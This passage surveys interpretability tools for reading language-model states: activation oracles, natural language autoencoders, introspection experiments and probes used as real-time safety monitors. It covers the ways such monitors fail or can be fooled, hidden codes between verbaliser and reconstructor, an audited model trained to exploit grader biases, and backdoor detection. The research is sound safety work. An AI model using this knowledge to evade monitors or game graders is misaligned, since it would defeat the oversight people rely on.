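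To use a verbaliser, a researcher runs the model under study (the target) and copies some of its states, which is a passive read. The researcher then inserts the copies into a run of the verbaliser, alongside a question about them. This is an intervention on the verbaliser, much like steering. The verbaliser's answer may therefore come from the target's states, the wording of the question, or what the verbaliser learned in its own training.

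### How an activation oracle receives a state

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers to answer questions of any kind about a model's states. Each of these oracles is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each copied state, followed by the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its own state h at each placeholder to

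h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where v is the state copied from the target. The formula keeps the oracle's own state and adds the target's direction, rescaled to the length of h. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. A target state of (0, 20) points along the second axis, so the oracle's state becomes (3, 9). A target state of (0, 2) would give exactly the same result, so the oracle cannot use anything that the target encodes only in a state's length.

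The formula adds to the oracle's state instead of replacing it because, when the developers tried replacement, the states at the placeholders grew about 100,000 times longer during training (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*).

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a system prompt (the hidden instructions a chatbot receives), answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the copied states. They knew the right answer in every case because they had the text. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets.

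In one test, based on the game Taboo, each model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, where the model follows an encoded instruction and conceals it, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracles also matched or beat the best method that only prompts the model.

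### Withholding the states

Many earlier tests of verbalisers could not distinguish answers read from the target's states from answers the verbaliser supplied itself. For example, if the target is given the words "United States" and the verbaliser must name the country's currency, the verbaliser could read "dollar" from the target's states, or it could recover only "United States" and supply "dollar" itself.

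In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether tools that describe a model's internal states in words read those states. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's states but not by prompting the model. They compared a verbaliser that received the states with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that received only the input text and the question. The verbaliser used Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the method from which activation oracles developed. In a further test, they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the states and gave only this reconstruction to the question-answering model. The table shows the share of correct answers.

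| Question | States (LIT) | Input text only | Text rebuilt from states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Withholding the states did not lower the average score, and with Ministral 8B it raised it from 0.61 to 0.68. Patchscopes, which inserts a state into an untrained copy of the model, did much worse than the text alone in both models (0.38 and 0.27).

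These results show that the test cannot distinguish a verbaliser that reports the target's knowledge from one that recovers the text and answers from its own knowledge. The verbaliser must have taken at least the subject of the question from the states, because it had no other access to the input. LIT scored higher than the text-only model on the two questions about athletes, but only LIT's verbaliser had been fine-tuned on an extra set of questions and answers, so the states may not explain the difference.

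Li and colleagues then made the two models' knowledge differ. When the verbaliser had knowledge that the target lacked, it often used that knowledge to answer, which made the target appear to have it too.

### Facts that are absent from the text

The best reply to this criticism is that oracles have recovered facts that were in neither the text nor their own training data. Li and colleagues had used invented biographies in their test with differing knowledge, and earlier verbalisers had done little better than chance. In a similar test, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, including each person's favourite food, sport and board game. They then gave a model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle about her favourite food.

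The oracle had trained only on states from the original model, which had never seen the biographies. For the open models, it was right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained verbaliser. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35 per cent of the time. Guessing is unlikely to explain the improvement, so some of the information probably came from the states. But most of the oracle's answers were wrong, and it gave no indication of which ones.

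The secret-word test is also evidence that these tools read activations. Torrielli and colleagues used 20 secret words and copied activations only from the prompt, which never contained the word. Without those activations, the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5 per cent of the time. Four oracles answering freely were right 22 to 43 per cent of the time.

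Three controls can together separate the possible sources of an answer. The table shows what should happen to the answer under each.

| Source of the answer | Insert states from another input | Give the text but no states | Change a fact in the target's weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question's wording | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| The verbaliser's knowledge, applied to text it recovers | Changes | Stays | Stays |
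| Knowledge the target added | Changes | Disappears | Changes |

The first control shows only that the answer depends on the states, so it is not enough by itself. The third control is the most informative, but researchers can use it only when they can train the target themselves. Even then, a successful result, like a successful probe, does not show that the target was using the fact.

### Rebuilding the state from its description

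For most states, nobody knows what a correct description would be. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for correct answers by training two models together. A verbaliser turns a state h into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a state, ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that makes ĥ close to h. The researchers score the pair by the share of variance explained:

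1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average state. A reconstructor that always returned the average state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their pairs for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score proves that the text carries a lot of information about the state for a reader that interprets it as the reconstructor does. It does not prove that the text is true when a person reads it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a short proof. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor, and σ a rule that exchanges texts, for example by swapping "question" and "statement" everywhere. If the verbaliser applies the rule and the reconstructor reverses it, then

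R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

so every reconstruction is the same as before, although every description now calls questions statements.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the two models were not relying on exact wording. They could still consistently swap one meaning for another without these tests detecting it. This is unlikely because both models first learn from summaries in ordinary English. But another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote those summaries by reading the text and imagining what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The verbaliser therefore starts by learning plausible accounts of a model's thoughts, whether or not they are true of the target.

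Its descriptions contain many false details. For a text on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

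The researchers argue that a description nobody asked for is better evidence than an answer to a leading question. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" could have guessed yes from the question. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language, which supports the explanation independently of the verbaliser.

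### Editing the description

Researchers can also use a description to change a model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two results. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time.

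The vector might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that increased odd answers more than a random vector did. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so the vector did more than make a particular word more likely.

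This shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a direction with the expected effect. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because a vector for "penalty" might change the answer even if the state contained nothing about a reward. Applying the same vector at tokens whose descriptions never mention the reward would help test this.

The same pairs also helped in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned about these biases from fabricated documents. AI agents using the tool found the root cause without access to the documents, and the descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study from those documents.

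The verbaliser's descriptions in the audit could still have come from its own weights, because it began as a copy of the model under investigation. Its training text left out the fabricated documents, but the model it was copied from had already been trained on them. The oracles in the test with invented people did not have this advantage. Verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the scoring system, which suggests that the states also mattered. Running the auditing verbaliser on states from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how much of its output comes from its own weights.

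### Choosing between similar accounts

A person who relies on these descriptions needs to be able to use them to tell a true account of a model from a plausible false one. Denamganaï tested whether descriptions from natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B make this possible. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote true statements about the conversation and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two details changed. A second language model then read only the verbaliser's description and picked the statement that the description supported.

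The false versions can give themselves away through their style, so Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions of other conversations. This gives the score that the judge can reach with no relevant evidence, called the floor. The gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right description closes:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With the Qwen descriptions, the judge scored 0.615, which is 12 per cent of the way from the floor of 0.563 to a perfect score. The equivalent figure was about 25 per cent with Gemma's descriptions and 92 to 100 per cent when the judge read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation they came from, with a score of 0.857 when the false statements described other conversations. An activation oracle for Gemma reached 19 per cent, no better than the autoencoder, but Denamganaï gave it only a generic request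 to describe the text and used a layer the oracle had not been trained on.

A careful reader could judge all of these statements from the conversation alone, so a verbaliser could never do better. A second test measured something the text does not reveal, which was whether a hint had changed the model's answer. Each prompt contained a hint pointing to one answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model gave that answer. Separate runs without the hint showed that in some cases it would have given the same answer anyway. A linear probe on the model's internal state could detect whether the hint had made the difference, but the verbaliser's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information.

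### What silence and confidence mean

An oracle can also learn to leave out what an auditor wants to find. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on their states. For models that gave hints and had trained only on the word-hiding game, the oracle trained on the leaf model was the worst at finding "leaf".

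| Oracle trained on states from | Hidden word named exactly (%) |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94 |
| A model hiding a different word | 71 |
| A model hiding the same word | 35 |

When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, so the blind spot comes from the oracle's training rather than from the model it examines. A probe could still decode the hidden word from the oracle's internal states. Removing the oracle's extra weights from layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to name the word, which suggests the loss happens between those states and the oracle's output.

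The oracle may have learned to ignore the word's trace because the trace was present throughout training but never helped it give a correct answer. The study covers only five words and one base model, but it is a reason not to treat an oracle's failure to report something as evidence that it is absent. It also suggests testing each oracle on properties that researchers have planted, and using an oracle that was not trained on the suspect model.

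An oracle's stated confidence is no better guide. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways of getting a confidence score from four oracles, using 6,000 secret-word questions for each. The table shows the range across the four oracles. AUROC measures how well each score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

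| Source of the confidence score | Answers correct (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Relative probability of each of the 20 possible words | 53–65 | 0.92–0.96 |

One oracle gave its confidence as "100" almost every time. Agreement among repeated answers was much more useful and, after tuning on a few known words, was also the best-calibrated score for free answers. Giving the oracle a list of possible words worked best, because most of its wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which the list excluded.

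Because the oracle has to choose from the list, it gives an answer even if the state contains none of the listed words. Agreement has a similar weakness outside this test, since a verbaliser that repeatedly gave the same answer from its own knowledge would agree with itself perfectly. These scores can therefore help to rank answers only after other controls have shown that the verbaliser is reading the states.

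### Predicting what would change a behaviour

Researchers often use these tools to explain why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested whether the tools help them do this. The study's system, CHIVE, searches real conversations for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

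They used such experiments to build claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Other versions of the predictor could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

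None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone, for either target model. This held with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after automated searches for better prompts and settings for the tools. The tools did change the predictor's answers. For the randomNum mistake, one tool described the model as probably generating an integer "between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. But other outputs missed the cause or misled the predictor, which offset the helpful ones.

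The researchers also found that the outputs usually mentioned the prompt feature and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but not the link between them. Among claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included this causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. We would expect this even from a tool that read states perfectly, because a state can contain two things without showing that one depends on the other. The sparse autoencoder, which does not write free text from its own knowledge, also failed, so the failures cannot be explained entirely by verbalisers inventing content.

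The study excluded tools that intervene, since a predictor that could edit the prompt or the states could simply run the experiment. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note that most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, whereas audits of new models look at more complex conduct, such as writing code to fool a grader, which might leave clearer traces in the states. They still regard the tools as useful for suggesting what a model may be representing, but advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive until someone has changed the prompt or the states and observed the result. They add that most published audits do not compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the conversation alone, so it is usually unclear how much the tool added.

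## Whether a monitor changes the model it watches

Researchers usually apply a verbaliser to recorded states, so it cannot affect what the model has already written. A monitor runs while the model is in use, and if it alters the states it reads, its readings may describe a run that would not have happened without it. A monitor can copy the model's states, replace them with its own reconstruction, or prompt the model with a question, and each method affects the run differently.

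### Copying, splicing and asking

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes on copied states, once diagnostic tools, became active safety monitors. The company Reflection AI, for example, built a probe into the software that runs its model Beam. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), the probe reads Beam's states at every token and scores how likely it is that the user or the model is doing something harmful. With a threshold that flagged at most 5 per cent of harmless validation conversations, it caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in new conversations. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read only the text, caught 72.7 per cent. This doesn't prove that the states contain more information than the text, because only the probe had trained on a million labelled passages.

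Comparing the logits with and without the probe shows whether it is passive. In a busy service, the batch may be hard to hold fixed for this comparison. Even a probe that changes no state takes time, and the delay could change which requests the software batches together, and therefore how it rounds. When Beam's probe shared a graphics processor with the model, output for 64 simultaneous users fell by 4.8 per cent, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With an extra processor for the probe, output fell by 0.6 per cent.

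A passive probe can still read the wrong numbers. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library that runs probes on live models. For some models, a widely used serving program stores the residual stream as two parts and later overwrites both. A probe that took only the first part would receive the MLP's output, so the library adds the two parts together in separate memory. Khatri checked that the sums matched the states from another program to within one part in a thousand. A probe in this library can also stop a response, which changes what the user receives but not the states that triggered the stop.

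Training a model on a monitor's outputs can change the internal states the monitor reads, much as fine-tuning changed the states of the models that predicted orbits.

A module spliced into the run does alter it, because later layers compute from the module's output. For example, if a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original state, any error in the reconstruction enters the run. In the two-number network whose output is 3a, a reconstruction that turns (2, 1) into (1.8, 1) lowers the output from 6 to 5.4. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about recent research that used transcoders, which replace parts of a model with a separately trained approximation. The features found in the approximation may not be exactly what the model computes.

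We again compare the logits with and without the module, but here we should expect a difference and need to measure its size. Adding the reconstruction error back, so that ĥ + (h − ĥ) = h, should remove the difference apart from rounding. A monitor can avoid the problem by running the autoencoder on a copy of the state and discarding the reconstruction.

Asking the model a question adds text to its context, which can change everything the model writes next but not the states it has already computed. An operator can avoid this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation and discarding the copy. The original should continue with the same logits as if nobody had asked. Alfano and colleagues' text monitors put the question to a different model instead.

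Asking a separate copy of the model for a verdict still affects the states that a probe would read in that copy. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) measured this effect with 744 pairs of programs, each with one honest program and one containing a working backdoor. Language models read each program either with no instruction to judge it or with a request for a verdict, and the study then tested how well linear probes detected the backdoors. The last two columns give the average number of backdoors missed when 1 per cent of programs contained a backdoor and auditors could inspect 2 per cent of all programs.

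| Model | AUROC, no request | AUROC, verdict requested | Missed, no request | Missed, verdict requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.979 | 0.953 | 2.65 | 3.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.944 | 0.969 | 4.95 | 2.18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.936 | 0.977 | 6.60 | 1.98 |

The request made backdoors easier to detect in two models and harder in the third. Each probe only read the model's internal states, but the request had changed those states.

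### Asking a model about an injected concept

A model's answer to a question about its own states is useful for monitoring only if the answer depends on those states. Researchers can test for this dependence by adding a known signal to the states and asking the model whether it detects one.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect concepts injected into their activations. Lindsey told each model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To represent a word such as "bread", Lindsey took the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words, then added the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model answered. A trial counted as a success only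 if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. Without an injection, the publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 in 100.

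One possible explanation is that the injection made the model more likely to talk about bread, and that claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the question to invite the model to name any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate was 18 per cent, so this explanation doesn't seem to account for the result.

The wording of the prompt matters more in other cases. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By default, the model denied that anything had happened. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. The information in the model's answers about which of nine concepts it had received also rose,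 from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would require about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally likely, but they argue that the increase rules out generic noise.

### When confusion looks like detection

The main objection is that an injection may just confuse a model and make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection or confusion?*, a blog post about small open models, reports that steered models also sometimes said "yes" when asked whether 1 + 1 = 3.

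Comparing the answers to the two questions isn't enough to settle this. Suppose the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" is normally −3 for the question about injected thoughts and −5 for the arithmetic question. An injection that adds 4 to both differences makes them 1 and −1. The model now answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, which looks like detection even though the injection shifted both differences by the same amount.

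Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This is evidence against general confusion, but it would be stronger with the logits. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) requires a model's detection rate to exceed its false-alarm rate. This excludes models that always say "yes", but not models that say "yes" only when an injection has confused them.

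*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared the logits for "yes" and "no" in Llama 3.1 8B. With the strongest injection at the first layer, detection accuracy appeared to be 97.3 per cent after a correction for the model's usual preference for "no". But the injection raised the gap between the logits ("yes" minus "no") by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999, so a general shift towards "yes" explained all of the apparent detection. The gap had started at −3.96, so the shift was too small to make the model say "yes" on average.

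A general shift towards "yes" can't help a model identify where a concept was injected. Hahami and colleagues showed the same model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one. The model answered correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They repeated each comparison with the strengths swapped, so a preference for the first or second sentence couldn't explain the result. Accuracy on both tasks fell to chance when they injected the concept in later layers instead of an early one.

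Zou and colleagues added an option to report that nothing happened, because a model that must choose a sentence can't do so. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens in the prompt, or made no change, and the model had to give the token's label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own text as a clue. The table averages results over six sets of labels, such as digits and letters, in order or shuffled.

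| Model | Correct position, with injection (%) | False alarms, without injection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 10.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0 | 12.2 |

All three models did far better than guessing, but they would be unreliable for detecting injections. With shuffled digits as labels, LLaMA reported an injection in 87 per cent of the runs that had none. The models may also do worse on typical concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located most accurately in earlier trials.

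Two controls show that the models weren't responding to just any change. When the injected vector was random but had the same length, the models located the injection less often than they would have by guessing. They also did badly when the concept's word replaced one of the ten tokens and nothing was injected.

Zou and colleagues then traced how the models produced their answers. A small group of attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers patched the middle-layer heads with outputs from an injection at one position and the later heads with outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the position used for the later heads. General confusion would not predict that the two groups of heads have different roles.

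### A signal that the model does not report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reached a much more negative conclusion about eight open models. While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara altered part of its computation, for example by scaling a state or replacing it, and then asked whether anything had changed. The answers had to pass three comparisons:

- Sham runs, in which Ferrara asked the same question without altering anything.
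- Random changes, ideally matched to the real alteration by how much they disturbed the output.
- A second copy of the model, which saw only the visible text.

Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, the models' answers distinguished the two about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5007 against 0.5 for chance. But a linear probe on the altered layer's states identified the altered runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0 per cent in Mistral-7B. Probes on later layers made no errors on 48 held-out examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report such changes, and it classified 100 altered and 100 sham runs without a mistake.

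The precise result comes from only two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The test of all eight had 508 usable pairs, too few to rule out modest abilities in individual models. The random changes closely matched the real alteration's effect on the output only in Qwen. Qwen's yes-or-no answer never varied, but its stated confidence separated altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647, a difference that a monitor recording only the answer would miss.

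An alteration that stays active while the model reads the question may also change how the model represents the question, so the model could be answering a slightly different one. Ferrara compared this arrangement with one in which the alteration ended before the question. Results were at chance in both, but each arrangement had only 10 to 12 pairs per model, so the comparison gives little evidence about the size of this effect.

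Ferrara's results are compatible with the successful location experiments, because Ferrara's alterations did not represent any particular concept, and Zou and colleagues' models couldn't locate random vectors either. Models may be able to report some injected concepts without detecting arbitrary damage to their states. A probe could detect changes that the models didn't report, which is the more useful finding for monitoring. Even a model that reliably detected injections might not be able to describe its ordinary states, since nobody injects concepts in normal use.

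### Judging a monitor by its decisions

An operator needs to know whether a monitor leads to better decisions. ObserverBench therefore fixes what each monitor may read, which actions are available and how heavily each mistake is penalized, then compares the resulting losses.

In one task, an assistant receives requests to read, delete or otherwise handle files, half of which exceed the user's permissions. The system can block the 10 per cent of requests with the highest scores and send the next 10 per cent for review. The table gives the average loss, which counts both missed harm and unnecessary interventions. For "Severity", Erramilli multiplied the score by the known harm of the requested action.

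| Score used to rank requests | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Probe | 3.334 |
| Probe × severity | 2.155 |
| Text classifier × severity | 2.032 |
| Model's own output score × severity | 1.744 |
| Exact knowledge of the risk | 1.740 |

The first probe separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. It still led to poor decisions because it used up limited blocks and reviews on forbidden reads and let through deletions, which were more harmful. Taking severity into account lowered the AUROC to 0.954 but also reduced the loss by about a third.

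The model's own output, scored as the logit for blocking the request minus the logit for allowing it, did better than either probe. Anyone who could see those logits had no need for a probe. Erramilli added the text and output comparisons after seeing the probe's results, so they are less conclusive than a planned test. They still show how a probe can read a state correctly but provide only information already available in the prompt or output.

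Erramilli recommends four checks before anyone claims that an internal signal helps:

1. See whether the model's output is already good enough.
2. Train a classifier on the input text with the same labels as the probe.
3. Test whether the signal remains when nobody asks the model for a verdict.
4. Measure performance with the attack rate, review budget and costs expected in use.

The results for probes were more favourable on the backdoor task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe used without asking the model for a verdict had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.868 for the text classifier and 0.830 for a classifier that used the model's output probabilities. But the attackers in these tests didn't know about the monitor, so the results don't show how it would perform against people trying to evade it.

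Sarfati's study of coding agents, *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, shows how much the comparison matters. Sarfati trained a probe to predict whether the model's next command would change an existing file. The first version had an AUROC of 0.981, but knowing only which tool the model was about to use gave 0.959. Sarfati then removed the editing tool and compared each overwrite with a harmless command of the same kind. The new probe scored 0.986 and caught 93.8 per cent of overwrites before the model had written the command, with false alarms on 2.9 per cent of the matched harmless commands.

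The model often wrote no reasoning before a command, so a text monitor would have had nothing new to read. When it did, a language model that read the reasoning scored 0.893, and the probe scored 0.994. The probe also flagged 24 of 40 edits to files the agent itself had created. Whether those are false alarms depends on what the operator wants to prevent.

### When a monitor guides an intervention

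A monitor's reading can also be used to set how strongly to steer a model. The monitor must then measure the effect of steering accurately, as well as the starting state. Suppose a property has the value 0 and we want it to be 1. The monitor reads it correctly at first, but each unit of steering raises the reading by 1 and the property by only 0.5. If we steer until the reading is 1, the property will be 0.5.

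For a system that responds along straight lines, Erramilli gives the error that remains once the monitor reports success:

remaining error = −m₀ − ρê₀

Here m₀ is the property's starting value minus the starting reading, and ê₀ is how far that reading was from the goal. The ratio ρ is how much more the property responds to steering than the reading does, divided by the reading's response. In the example, m₀ is 0, ê₀ is 1 and ρ is −0.5, so the remaining error is 0.5. The monitor needs to be accurate only about the changes that the steering makes.

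Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, proposes testing such predictions on interventions that the researcher did not use to build them. The method writes a set of measured effects as

ỹ = Ax + w

Each row of A records which components an intervention changed and by how much, x contains the estimated effect of each component, and w is what the estimates don't explain. If changing one attention head lowers a score by 3 and changing another lowers it by 2, the estimates predict a drop of 5 when both change. A measured drop of 8 would show that the heads interact and that the description needs another term. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, adding up the separate effects was enough after a simple correction, and it predicted the effects of new interventions with an R² of 0.983. In GPT-2 Small, the task with Mary and John needed interaction terms.

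A correct prediction about the target doesn't show that everything else stayed the same. Erramilli tested this with a small transformer trained on text from two independent hidden processes, for which the correct internal estimates are known exactly. The monitor and the steering direction both mixed the target estimate with half of the unrelated one. Steering reduced the target's mean squared error from 25.02 to 4.81, but movement in the unrelated estimate rose from 0.037 to 0.079. Because both were mixed, the experiment can't show whether the monitor or the steering direction caused the extra movement.
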